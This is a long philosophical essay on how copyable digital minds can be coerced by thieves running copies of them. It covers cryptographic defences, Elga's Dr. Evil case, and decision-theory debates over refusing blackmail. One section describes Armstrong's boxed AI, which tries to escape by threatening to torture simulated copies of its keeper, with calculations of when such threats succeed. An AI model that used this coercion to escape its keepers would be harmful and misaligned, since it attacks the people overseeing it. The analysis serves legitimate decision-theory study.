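A thief who can't rewind the engineer can still delete her or leave her switched off. One reader of Christiano's post asked how many attackers would be willing to enslave copies of someone but not to kill her painlessly. If there are few such attackers, the guarantee protects her from very little. The reply was that an attacker with nothing to gain from running her wouldn't start her at all. The reader accepted this for attackers who want to profit from running minds, such as a cheap hosting company that secretly puts its customers to work.

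The thief also has a reason not to delete her, since he can't get a password from a deleted mind. But he can threaten to delete her, and the guarantee doesn't protect her from that threat. If he controls the network, he can also cut her off from everyone she knows. Her home then becomes comfortable solitary confinement, which she can escape only by pausing herself.

People normally keep backups to protect themselves against deletion, but a single-timeline guarantee makes backups nearly useless because the controller can't distinguish starting an old one from rewinding. The engineer's friends could bring a backup up to date by feeding it every signed input she had received since, in the original order, but if she spent her last month on the thief's machine, only he has those inputs. They could instead arrange for several trusted parties to certify that she was lost and authorise a restart.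 She would then lose everything since the backup, and a thief who deceived the certifiers would gain another attempt.

That last concession may be acceptable. Goldwasser and colleagues extend their method to programs that can run a fixed number of times. If the certifiers could never authorise more than ten restarts, a thief who captured all of them would have about a 1% chance of succeeding against someone who yields to one story in a thousand. The number of runs must be small to provide this protection, but it can be more than one.

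A more serious problem is that the thief may not need the engineer herself for his experiments. He could train a model on everything she has said and written, try his stories on the model, and save the best for her. Her home can't prevent this, because anything she tells the outside world reveals something about how she thinks. The reader who raised the problem suggested that she pass all her words through a program that removes her personal style, or talk only to people who keep few records, but admitted that either would make it hard for her to form lasting friendships with outsiders.

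Like the model trained on a diary, this imitation couldn't supply the password, but it could make his one real attempt much better. If practice on the model raises the chance that a story works from one in a thousand to one in ten, she still faces a 10% risk even if he is limited to a single attempt. The argument for prevention depends on each attempt having a small chance of success, and the limit can't ensure that if the thief can practise elsewhere.

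Someone the thief scans against her will has no home, and neither does a backup made before its owner moved into one. If the engineer's stolen backup is unprotected, nothing she installs today will help the copies the thief makes from it. Christiano described the design as a fun problem in cryptography, not a general solution, and expected trust and physical control of the hardware to protect most digital people. Those people would then depend on ordinary computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think people may be able to keep the computers that run emulations secure, and on that basis they tentatively favour developing the technology in the open. They warn that openness might make it more dangerous if computers are deeply insecure.

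### Defences that need no special hardware

A public record could partly replace the counter. Muraleedharan and colleagues observe that, without quantum keys, enforcing single use requires something like a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together) or a trusted bulletin board. Another reader of Christiano's post worked out how a digital person might use such a ledger. The digital person would regularly post her name and a fingerprint of her current state, then refuse to continue until many later entries had appeared. If she found posts from other runs of herself, she would stop.

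The thief could show her an old version of the ledger and write the later entries himself, but on a well-designed ledger that would take a great deal of computing power. She would not notice exactly identical runs, because they would post identical fingerprints. An interrogator learns nothing new from such runs, but anyone who counts each run as a separate experience would still object to them.

The engineer can also protect a secret by not knowing it. Christiano's suggestion that a digital person might be unable to read her own source code follows the same principle. This works best if everyone knows she lacks the secret, because a thief who is unsure whether she knows the password might still interrogate thousands of copies. But she can't avoid knowing some things a thief may want, such as who her friends are or what would frighten her manager.

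A secret can be split among several people so that they can use it together even though none of them has it. Suppose the password is 41,873,206. The bank picks a random eight-digit number, say 73,510,448, and gives it to the engineer. Her colleague gets 68,362,758. The two add up to 141,873,206, and dropping the leading 1 leaves the password. The thief learns nothing about the password from the engineer's number, because it is random and compatible with every possible password. Cryptographers call this secret sharing. In other versions, any two out of three people can recover the secret, so the bank isn't locked out if one of them dies.

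The thief needs both minds to defeat this arrangement. If he has a 10% chance of stealing each snapshot and the thefts are independent, he gets both 1% of the time. If the bank keeps everyone's backups on one server, he gets both as easily as one. He can also use the engineer's copies to learn how she talks to her colleague, then telephone the colleague in her voice. He gets only one attempt at that call because he can't rewind the colleague, so his position is much worse than the one he started from.

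Programs designed to survive resetting avoid the weakness of the coloured-network proof, in which the verifier can ask different questions about the same shuffle. In the resettable proofs of Canetti and colleagues, roughly, the verifier must first commit to all his questions, and the prover derives her random choices from that commitment, using a secret function whose outputs look random. If he resets her and commits to the same questions, he gets the same answers. If he changes the questions, the shuffles change too, so he can't combine the new answers with the old ones.

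Even for programs, the method can't protect proofs of knowledge such as Schnorr's, so Canetti and colleagues recommend that a device identify itself by proving that a hard mathematical statement is true. In *Resettably Secure Computation*, Goyal and Sahai began to extend resistance to resetting from proofs to calculations that two parties carry out together.

In one of Christiano's homes, such a program could hold the bank's key, keep it hidden from the engineer, and use it only when she approved a payment. A copy of her then couldn't reveal the key, whatever the thief told it, but it could still approve a payment. Without a single-timeline guarantee, the thief can request a transfer, receive the bank's challenge, and rerun her with different stories until one copy approves the transfer. He then gets the money, unless the bank also requires approval from a colleague whose mind he can't run.

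## The view that the target should surrender because it may be the copy

If no such limits are in place, the engineer may have to answer the thief's message without knowing whether she is in the bank or in his machine. On one view, she should send the password even if she cares only about herself, because she may be the copy he is about to torture. Elga defended this conclusion for a case in which the target is a villain.

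### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Dr. Evil, in an impregnable battlestation on the Moon, is preparing to destroy the Earth with a bomb. The Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) can't reach him, so it sends him a letter explaining that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both are reading the letter. If, within ten minutes, Dup does what would amount to deactivating the battlestation and surrendering, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. The PDF addresses the letter to "Dear Sir" and apologises for not using a name, since any name would be wrong for one of the two readers.

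Dr. Evil knows that the PDF never sends false or misleading messages. Elga describes two ways he might respond. He might think that nothing has changed, because he was certain of being Dr. Evil before the letter came, his station is as safe as ever, and he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. On this view, Dup will be equally certain of being Dr. Evil, and mistaken, but Dup's mistake gives Dr. Evil no reason to doubt who he is. Or he might reason that he and Dup are in exactly the same state of mind, so he should be unsure which of them he is. If he is Dup, he will be tortured unless he surrenders, and his plans aren't worth that risk.

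Elga thinks the defiant response is a mistake because it depends on memories that Dr. Evil no longer has reason to trust. Dup also remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, though Dup never did. The memories are still good evidence of what happened to Dr. Evil, but not evidence that it happened to the person remembering it. Elga compares this to receiving a transplanted memory of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. You should believe that somebody once held such a bear, but not that you did.

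Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is just as likely to be his duplicate, Dup, and should therefore surrender. Elga is not entirely comfortable with this conclusion, partly because Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his station with brains in the same state of mind as his own and arranging to torture any that surrendered.

The letter can work without changing Dr. Evil's beliefs about what the world is like. He can believe all along that the PDF will torture Dup unless Dup surrenders, and not care. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) uses the case to illustrate how beliefs about one's own place in the world guide action: if he comes to believe "I am Dup", and doesn't want to suffer, he has a motive to surrender.

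### The keeper and the boxed AI

In Stuart Armstrong's 2010 version, the target is a human guarding a boxed AI that can communicate only through a text terminal. After failing to talk its way out, the AI threatens to create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years unless he releases it. It then revises the threat, saying it will put every copy in the situation he was in five minutes ago, replay his experiences since then, and torture only the copies that refuse to release it. It asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

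That question wouldn't trouble a keeper who was sure that the AI had not made any copies yet. In the blogger Scott Alexander's retelling, the AI avoids this problem by saying that it made a million copies five minutes ago and that they are all hearing the same words as the real keeper. Almost everyone who hears the threat is then a copy. All million and one of them will probably want to obey, including the real keeper, who is the only one who can open the box. Alexander calls this "simulation capture".

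He also suggests, in a half-serious piece for April Fools' Day, that the AI might capture the keeper more literally. If identical runs of a mind amount to a single stream of consciousness, the keeper is at first both inside and outside the box. When the AI alters the simulated runs, the stream divides, and 99.9999% of it ends up in the simulation. Bostrom and Shulman suggest instead that two runs produce twice as much experience. The case for surrender doesn't depend on which view is right, because it requires only that the keeper can't tell which of the minds hearing the threat is his.

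The reasoning is the same as Dr. Evil's, but a reader may well feel differently about the outcome, because Dr. Evil saves the Earth by surrendering, while the keeper may endanger it. The keeper also has much less reason to believe what he hears, since the AI he is guarding wants to get out, whereas Elga stipulates that the philosophers are honest. However, Armstrong also asks what the keeper should do if he knows that the AI's design makes it trustworthy.

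### How many copies it takes

Suppose there is one original and *N* copies. The original loses *L* by surrendering and nothing by refusing. A copy suffers a harm *T* if it refuses and nothing if it surrenders. If the target has equal credence in being each of them, its credence in being the original is 1/(*N* + 1), and its credence in being a copy is *N*/(*N* + 1). The average losses are therefore:

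surrendering: *L*/(*N* + 1)

refusing: *NT*/(*N* + 1)

Both have the same denominator, so surrendering is better when *N* × *T* is greater than *L*. If *L* is 1,000,000 and *T* is 50,000, the two choices are equally bad with 20 copies, and surrendering is better with more.

| Number of copies | Chance of being the original | Average loss from surrendering | Average loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
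| 1 | 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 25,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 21 | 47,619 | 47,619 |
| 100 | 1 in 101 | 9,901 | 49,505 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,001 | 1 | 50,000 |

Extra copies do little to make refusing worse, because a selfish target fears only its own torture. They mainly reduce the expected loss from surrendering, since the loss will almost certainly fall on someone else. An attacker with enough hardware can therefore succeed with a mild threat. With a million copies, any harm greater than 1 would make a selfish target give up something worth 1,000,000.

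With only one copy, surrender makes sense only if *T* is greater than *L*. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) describes Dr. Evil as weighing his plans against a 50% risk of torture, but there is also a 50% chance that he is Dup and has no working bomb to give up. The equal probabilities cancel out, so the choice depends on whether torture would be worse for him than abandoning his plans. Azhar and colleagues state this condition explicitly when they agree that he should surrender, though they reject Elga's derivation of equal credence.

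The same inequality applies to a target who is sure of being the original but cares about the copies. Say the thief tells the engineer that he will torture all *N* copies unless she, the original, sends the password. She believes him and minds each copy's pain as much as her own. Surrendering would harm her by *L*, and refusing would harm the copies by *N* × *T*, so she should surrender when *N* × *T* is greater than *L*. This is an ordinary hostage situation, like the first part of the AI's threat to its keeper.

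It matters here that her choice decides what happens to the copies. If each copy's fate depends on what that copy does, as in the PDF's letter, an engineer who knows she is the original can't rescue any of them by surrendering. She would need a further reason to think that they will choose as she does. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, uses the term "linking" for this kind of restriction on what two agents can jointly decide. Under CDT, she should ignore the copies' choices because she doesn't cause them. Any evidence that she is the original, such as a mark on the wall that the copies can't see, also makes her situation different from theirs, which may weaken the link.

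### What the argument assumes

The calculation uses equal credence, which Elga derives from his indifference principle, the rule that subjectively indistinguishable positions within one world deserve equal credence. Weatherson (2005) disputes the principle in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, arguing that not knowing who one is provides little or no guidance for a decision that depends on who one is. But a target doesn't need the principle if it can arrive at a credence *c* in being a copy some other way. Surrendering is then better when *c* × *T* is greater than (1 − *c*) × *L*. With the same figures as before, *c* has to be more than 20/21, or about 95%.

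That threshold makes the attacker's honesty very important. Suppose the engineer thinks the thief's story is 50% likely to be true, and doesn't think it any likelier merely because she has received his message. If the story is false, she is the original, so she can't be more than 50% confident that she is a copy, whether he claims to be running a hundred copies or a billion. On these figures she should refuse unless she is more than 95% sure that he is telling the truth. A worse threat would lower the threshold, which would fall to 50% if *T* were equal to *L*.

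An engineer who knows she is the original and adds up the copies' suffering has no such protection. If she thinks there is only a 1% chance that the copies exist, the expected harm from refusing is 1% of *N* × *T*, which is more than 1,000,000 once the thief claims over 2,000 copies. So the selfish and the caring target agree when the number of copies is certain, but can disagree when the attacker might be bluffing.

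Armstrong finds a similar division in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, giving her a drug between the two awakenings so that she forgets the first. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She should pay up to about 67 pence if she adds up her gains across awakenings, but no more than 50 if she averages them. Armstrong argues that an agent can't answer such questions from probabilities alone, because the right decision depends on how it values its copies.

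He also finds that "selfish" can be defined in ways that lead to either price. Some philosophers think Beauty should give more weight to possibilities with more awakenings. An engineer who reasoned like that would treat the message as evidence that there are many copies, and her doubts about the thief would no longer protect her.

The copies also have to be able to suffer. A human keeper convinced that no program could be conscious could ignore the threat, because he knows that he is conscious and would infer that he was outside the box. The engineer can't reason like this because she is already a program, and if she is conscious, a copy of her presumably is too.

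It also matters whom a selfish target cares about. Dr. Evil says he doesn't care about duplicates, but this could mean that he cares about "me", whoever that turns out to be, or about Dr. Evil. Armstrong gives the example of two nationalists from different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong". Their beliefs sound identical, but they want different things, which would be obvious if they named their countries.

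Elga's argument requires Dr. Evil to care about what happens to himself, whether he is the original or the copy, Dup. If he cared only about the original, Dup would have inherited that concern and would consider his own torture unimportant, so neither of them would surrender. The assumption seems fair for most people, since a copy in pain would hardly be comforted to know that the pain wasn't happening to the original.

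This assumption is less safe for fanatics. Armstrong also considers an agent devoted entirely to a cause, such as awaiting the Messiah or increasing the number of paperclips, that treats its own life and pleasure as secondary. Torture would matter to such an agent only if it set back the cause. A Dr. Evil who wanted the Earth destroyed more than he wanted anything for himself could conclude that he was probably Dup and still hold out.

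### Whether a copy's surrender achieves anything

The keeper may object that surrendering makes no sense whether he is inside or outside the box. The AI can't hurt him if he is outside, and he can't let it out if he is inside, because his keyboard and door are part of the simulation. Dup is in the same position as the simulated keeper, because the buttons he presses in his laboratory don't control a battlestation.

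This fails as an argument about what the copy should do. The copy can't give the attacker anything, but its choice still determines whether it suffers. The PDF asks only for actions that "correspond to" surrendering, so Dup can save himself by pressing buttons that do nothing else. Pressing them causes his good treatment, so even a follower of CDT who believed he was Dup would press them.

The objection is stronger as a doubt about whether the attacker would carry out the threat. Once a copy has refused, the attacker gains nothing directly by torturing it, since that copy never had anything to hand over. Elga rules out this doubt by stipulating that the PDF is perfectly honest. The thief has no such reputation, so the engineer may reasonably question whether he would go through with the torture.

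A simulated mind can also have the opposite problem, where its choice matters to the outside world but not to itself. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take just an opaque box, or take it together with a transparent one that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to leave the other one, and nothing otherwise. CDT normally recommends taking both, since the choice can't change what is already in the boxes. But the predictor may have made its forecast by simulating the player. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a player who thinks there is a 50% chance of being that simulation. Taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put in the million if the player is the simulation, and loses $1,000 if not, so on average it is better by $499,500.

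That calculation works only if the simulation wants the real player to be rich. In *Can you control the past?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a selfish simulation that expects the predictor to shut it down as soon as it has chosen, so it gains nothing from filling a box that somebody else will open. If the player begins 99% confident that both versions will take both boxes, taking one box is worth $5,000 on average and taking both is worth $5,500. Uncertainty about being the simulation therefore gives a selfish player no reason to take one box. Selfishness doesn't get Dr. Evil out of his difficulty, because the PDF has made Dup's own treatment depend on whether he surrenders.

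Another reply is that if the copy surrenders, the original does too, even though the copy's surrender doesn't cause the original's. Carlsmith describes a deterministic AI and its perfect copy, far apart and receiving identical inputs. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Unless a computer malfunctions, they must do the same thing, down to the sentences they write on their whiteboards. Causal decision theory recommends taking the thousand, because neither AI can affect what the other does. Carlsmith thinks this is plainly wrong, since the only possible outcomes are that both get a million or both get a thousand.

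The thief needs nearly the same conditions for the original and the copies anyway, to keep the engineer from working out whether she is the original or a copy. So if she sends the password, her copies probably do too, and if she is a copy, the original probably sends it as well. On this view, a copy is wrong to think its decision has no bearing on what happens outside.

But this supports surrender less than it appears to. The average losses in the table are calculated as if *L* matters only to the original, but the keeper may care whether the AI escapes even if he is a copy. Suppose he counts an escape as a loss of 1,000,000 whether he is the original or a copy, counts his own torture as a loss of 50,000, and doesn't mind what happens to the other copies. If he considers only what he causes, he multiplies the loss from an escape by the chance that he is the real keeper. With 100 copies, he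 expects to lose 9,901 by surrendering and 49,505 by refusing, so he surrenders.

If he accepts that every instance will choose as he does, he can't apply that discount. When he surrenders, so does the real keeper, and the AI escapes, so he loses the full 1,000,000. If he refuses, he still loses less than 50,000, because he can suffer only one copy's torture. He should therefore refuse however many copies the AI runs. He would again have to compare *N* × *T* with 1,000,000 only if he also cared about the other copies' suffering.

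## The view that the target should refuse every such threat

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and the risks of AI, also thinks the keeper should refuse. He replied to Armstrong's story that he always presses the reset button in such situations and so will never find himself in one. He meant that an AI able to simulate him would predict that the threat would only make him press the button, and so would have no reason to make it. His argument doesn't rely on switching the AI off before it tortures his copies, since it might already have done so.

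In the same discussion, Yudkowsky proposed a general rule: ignore all blackmail, but accept offers that benefit both sides. He thought the rule was obviously right but admitted he didn't know how to derive it. Seven years later, he and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a paper on FDT in which they derived refusal in at least some cases.

### Mechanical Blackmail

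Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a blackmailer with a secret that would cost him and his target $1,000,000 each if it came out. He has written a program that will publish the secret unless the target sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. He can't stop the program once it is running. Since publication would hurt him too, he starts it only if he predicts that the target will pay, and his predictions are always right. The target learns from a letter that the program is running.

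Under CDT, she should pay. Nothing she does now can affect whether the program started, so she is choosing between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can work this out in advance, so it is safe for him to start the program.

Under FDT, she chooses what her decision procedure outputs when it receives the letter as input. If it outputs "pay", the blackmailer foresees this, starts the program and collects $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", he foresees that and never starts the program, so she loses nothing. She should therefore refuse.

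To reason like this, she has to consider a world in which the letter never came, even though she is holding it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this seems odd, but they deny that she is ignoring the letter. She is deciding how to respond to it, and a different response would have changed whether she received it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe this kind of reasoning as choosing a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. The target picks the best rule as if she had not yet seen anything, then takes the action it assigns to what she has seen.

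If the predictor is perfect, no refuser receives the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a predictor who wrongly expects 0.09% of refusers to pay. A refuser then has a 0.0009 probability of losing $1,000,000, an average loss of $900, while someone who pays always loses $1,000. FDT still recommends refusing, even to a target who knows the blackmailer wrongly predicted that she would pay.

The two policies cost the same when the error rate is 0.1%. The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she should pay, but this is evidently a slip for 0.11%. Refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011%, but $1,100 at 0.11%. So FDT doesn't always recommend refusing.

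CDT also doesn't recommend paying everyone who sends such a letter. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes a homeowner who hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to her only if she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or if she has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would be a sure sign that she has no termites. Evidential decision theory recommends whichever act would be the best news, so it recommends paying.

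Under both CDT and FDT, she should refuse, because paying doesn't get rid of termites. If 1% of houses have them, homeowners who would pay lose $10,990 on average and those who would refuse lose $10,000. Predictions about her don't affect whether she has termites. But in Mechanical Blackmail, the harm depends on a prediction of what the target will do, and only an FDT agent takes that into account once the letter has arrived.

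### How much rarer refusing must make the threats

The same comparison works for any threat. Suppose the target loses *D* by giving in and *H* if the attacker carries out the threat. Someone who gives in will face *a* such threats on average, and someone who refuses will face *b*. If attackers always carry out their threats, the average losses are:

giving in: *a* × *D*

refusing: *b* × *H*

Refusing is the better policy when *a*/*b* is greater than *H*/*D*. For example, if the threatened harm is a thousand times worse than meeting the demand, refusing is better only if it makes the threats more than a thousand times rarer.

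| Case | Loss from giving in | Harm from refusing | How many times rarer refusing must make the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's password | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| The AI's keeper, 100 copies | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 5 |
| The AI's keeper, 1 million copies | 1,000,000 | 50,000,000,000 | 50,000 |

The keeper's figures count each copy's torture as a loss of 50,000, which assumes he minds it as much as his own. On these figures, an attacker can make refusal harder to justify by running more copies or demanding less, since both raise the ratio of threatened harm to demand. Whether the attacker would bother to threaten a known refuser is a separate question, which depends on the resources the threat would take.

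The result also depends on how many letters the blackmailer sends to people who give in. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that these people always receive exactly one. If the blackmailer overlooked a fifth of them, their average loss would fall to $800, less than the $900 that refusers lose. But if they each received five letters and paid every time, they would lose $5,000 each, and refusing would be the better policy up to an error rate of 0.5%.

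### The copy makes the same decision

Most blackmailers have to guess how a target will respond, but the thief can test the threat on the engineer's copy. Under FDT, her decision to refuse is also the copy's, so the copy refuses and the thief sees the threat fail.

According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), FDT gives an agent "costless commitment". When the agent faces an accurate predictor, it can treat its decision process like a public promise. It gets the advantages of having bound itself without needing a binding mechanism or an earlier chance to use one. This works better the more accurate the predictor is. So although the stolen snapshot makes the engineer vulnerable to torture and trickery, it also gives the thief the best possible evidence that she will refuse.

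Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and whose source code is about to be stolen. The agent has to commit to refusing blackmail before the theft, and should pay for the opportunity to do so.

The engineer would do better still if she could refuse in the test and pay when the threat was real. The copy's refusal would usually stop the thief from sending the threat, and if he sent it anyway, she would lose 10 instead of 100. To prevent this, he has to make the test look exactly like a real threat. If he succeeds, she can't answer the two differently.

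All this assumes that the thief runs a test and acts on the result. If he has already committed to threatening everyone, her refusal won't stop him.

### Roko's basilisk

In 2010, a user called Roko posted an idea on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded. Roko suggested that a future superintelligent AI might torture simulations of people to punish them for having foreseen it but not helped to create it. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature whose gaze kills, because it seemed to endanger only those who had thought about it.

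This AI doesn't exist and can't send anyone a message, so it can influence people now only through what they expect it to do later. By the time it could torture anyone, people would already have helped or not, and torturing them wouldn't change that. It could have a reason to punish only if people had helped because they expected punishment. The AI would gain nothing by threatening someone who would never help for that reason. In this respect she is like Yudkowsky with his reset button, except that here the target is trying to simulate the attacker.

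Someone inclined to yield would also have to decide which AI to obey, because she can just as easily imagine one that punishes people for helping to build it.

### Telling a threat from a trade

Someone who rejected every conditional demand could never buy bread, because a baker also withholds the bread until the customer pays. A target who refuses every threat therefore needs a way to distinguish threats from trades.

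Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, starts with the intuitive way to distinguish blackmail from trade, which is to compare each option with a default in which the other party does nothing. A trade leaves both sides better off than the default. A blackmailer gives his target two options that are both worse for her than the default, one of which is better for him than the default.

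Nesov doubts that this explains much. Once a blackmailer has made his threat, the default is no longer possible, so it isn't obvious why it should still matter. Without the default as a comparison, refraining from blowing up somebody's car looks like a generous gift. He suspects that people call something blackmail when they already sense, for reasons they can't inspect, that they shouldn't cooperate. If so, people who follow the advice to refuse blackmail still have to rely on intuition to identify it.

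A reader of Nesov's post suggested defining the default as what the other party would do if he thought the target couldn't respond to incentives. Suppose a passer-by says he will pull a drowning child out of a pond only for $1,000. He is making a threat if he would have saved the child anyway, but offering a trade, however repellent, if he would have walked on. This fits the strict sense of a threat, in which the harm would not otherwise be worth doing.

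Some attackers would do the harm even if they knew the target would refuse every threat. Suppose an attacker creates a billion minds, tortures them, and then offers to stop for good in exchange for something he wants. If he started the torture to get what he wants, a target with a policy of refusing threats should turn him down. But if he started because he enjoys it, her policy had no effect on his decision, and accepting the offer would benefit them both and the victims most of all.

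But this gives a blackmailer a reason to become a sadist, so that his threats count as offers. The reader who proposed the definition saw this problem and replied that an attacker wouldn't have made himself a sadist unless he expected targets to respond. A target who refuses threats may therefore have to find out how the attacker came to enjoy torture, which could mean looking far into his past and will rarely be possible. If she mistakes a sadist for a blackmailer, the torture continues for no purpose, while the opposite mistake encourages other blackmailers.

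Another reader suggested asking what the target wants other people to do. Someone who is known to pay for silence encourages people to go looking for her secrets, whereas being known to buy bread attracts bakers, which suits her.

This question is easier to answer than one about motives, but it can give a different result. Say a hosting company has been secretly running stolen copies of the engineer for their labour, and offers to delete them if she pays what that labour is worth. The company didn't start the copies to put pressure on her, so by the test of motive this is a trade. But if other companies learn that she paid, they may steal her backup in the hope of being paid too. She could safely accept the first offer only if nobody else heard that she had paid or could predict that she would.

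### The objection that refusing is a needless loss

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, thinks FDT's advice to a target who is already facing a threat is "insane". In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a man who has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if exposed, and can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. The man is certain he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage anyone in future. According to FDT, he should not pay, because people who refuse seldom face blackmail. Schwarz considers this irrelevant because the man is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

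Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a refuser who gets such a letter should refuse and take the loss, so the objection doesn't depend on a mistake about the theory. But it applies to fewer cases than it might seem to. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay $1 only if refusing makes the blackmail more than a million times rarer. Against a less accurate blackmailer, the man should pay according to both FDT and Schwarz.

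Schwarz grants that, across a whole population, selfish followers of FDT often do better than selfish followers of CDT, but he doesn't think this settles which theory is right. He would rather compare how well people do once they face a given problem, however they came to face it. By that standard, the man who pays $1 does far better than the man who is ruined. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his standard is better.

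He also points out that a follower of CDT can refuse blackmail if she has the right preferences. The engineer stands to lose 10 units by giving in and 100 by refusing. If she were proud enough to count the humiliation of giving in as a further loss of more than 90, refusing would be her best act even under CDT. Her copies would share her pride and refuse too, so the thief's test would fail. But she would also refuse when refusing did nothing to deter him, whereas a follower of FDT would then give in.

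One of FDT's defenders argued that Schwarz wrongly assumes the man is real. The defender said the man may be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction, and that his own decision determines whether he is real or hypothetical, since a man who refuses almost certainly never receives a real threat. When a reader raised this argument with Schwarz, Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

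Most people would probably agree with him, but a copyable mind has better reason for doubt. Suppose the thief tests the threat on one copy of each target and then, by mistake, sends it to 0.09% of the targets whose copies refuse. For every 10,000 engineers who refuse, 10,000 copies read the threat in a test and only 9 originals read it for real. If an engineer intends to refuse and can't tell whether she is a copy or an original, she has good reason to think she is in a test. The thief really runs the copy, so it isn't just a hypothetical reader.

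The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, gives two answers to people who say that the target might be a simulation. The first stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious, so anyone who is conscious knows she isn't the simulation. This doesn't help the engineer, since a copy of her is presumably as conscious as she is. The second, which still applies to her, is Carlsmith's point about Newcomb's problem that a selfish simulation would care about itself and not about the person outside.

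### MacAskill's bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), using a case without a blackmailer. A man must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if he takes it he will burn to death. The right box is empty and costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated him to see which box he would choose, and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right box. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. The man is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn or predict what he does.

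Under FDT, he should take the left box even though it holds the bomb, because someone who would take that box whatever he saw in it will almost certainly find it empty and save $100. MacAskill thinks this recommendation violates a principle that any theory of choice should satisfy, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, people who know exactly what each option will bring them should take the best one.

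In a reply to MacAskill, the AI researcher Abram Demski compares the man to a gambler who makes an excellent bet, loses, and then complains that betting was irrational. Demski thinks that anyone who describes a decision problem should also say how people come to face it, and should judge a policy by how well it works for all of those people. By that measure, taking the left box is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

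The comparison is imperfect because the gambler has already placed his bet, while the man facing the bomb can still choose the other box. Demski's argument works only if the man's choice now is part of the bet, since the predictor was forecasting that choice. If he is the kind of person who backs out on seeing the bomb, the predictor would almost certainly have known that.

The simulation makes the case harder to judge. One reader of MacAskill's essay asked what the simulated man saw. If he saw a bomb too, the real man can't be sure that he isn't the simulation. A selfish man might then reason that if he is simulated, his choice makes no difference to him, because the simulation will end as soon as he chooses, but if he is real, he will burn if he takes the left box. On that reasoning, he should pay the $100. Another reader replied that before opening his eyes, even this man would have wanted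 to commit himself to taking the left box.

### Whether a useful policy makes refusing rational

MacAskill proposes judging acts and dispositions separately, each by its effects, so it can be right to become someone who refuses blackmail but wrong to refuse once the blackmail arrives. Bentham's Bulldog draws the same distinction and complains that followers of FDT reject it without giving a reason. He knows of no academic decision theorist who accepts FDT, although Levinstein and Soares (2020) published a version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* in *The Journal of Philosophy*. He says Levinstein himself doesn't accept it.

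*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) tries to keep the advice to refuse while dropping the claim that refusing is rational. It recommends committing now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Someone who has made this commitment refuses blackmail out of loyalty to her past self, even if she thinks giving in would be rational. The essay treats it as an open empirical question whether a person could keep the commitment when her life was at stake.

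On all these views, the engineer should become a refuser before anyone steals her snapshot, if she can and if refusing would deter enough threats. The views differ on whether refusing is still rational afterwards, which can matter in practice for a copyable mind. Suppose she always does what she believes is rational, and she believes that giving in becomes rational once the threat arrives. Her copy will then give in during the test, and the thief will send the threat. To refuse reliably, she needs something that can overrule her judgment at that moment, such as pride, habit or loyalty to an earlier decision. A follower of FDT doesn't need this, because she still judges refusing to be rational when the threat arrives.

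Demski counts this in FDT's favour. A CDT follower who foresaw many of these problems would choose to face them as an FDT follower, but an FDT follower would have no reason to switch. Schwarz and MacAskill can accept this and still say it shows only which dispositions are useful.

### What the attacker's prediction depends on

MacAskill also argues that FDT often gives no definite advice, because nothing determines whether two physical processes are running the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The calculators are doing different sums if the sign means the same in both countries, but the same sum in different notation if it means the opposite abroad. Soares and Levinstein admit that a full version of FDT needs an account of when algorithms are similar, and they don't provide one.

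This difficulty is much smaller for exact copies. Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks FDT yields no verdict in almost every case, makes an exception for a predictor who runs an exact simulation of the target. A thief with a fresh snapshot is such a predictor. If he instead used a language model trained on the engineer's diary, it would be much less clear whether her decision determined what the model did.

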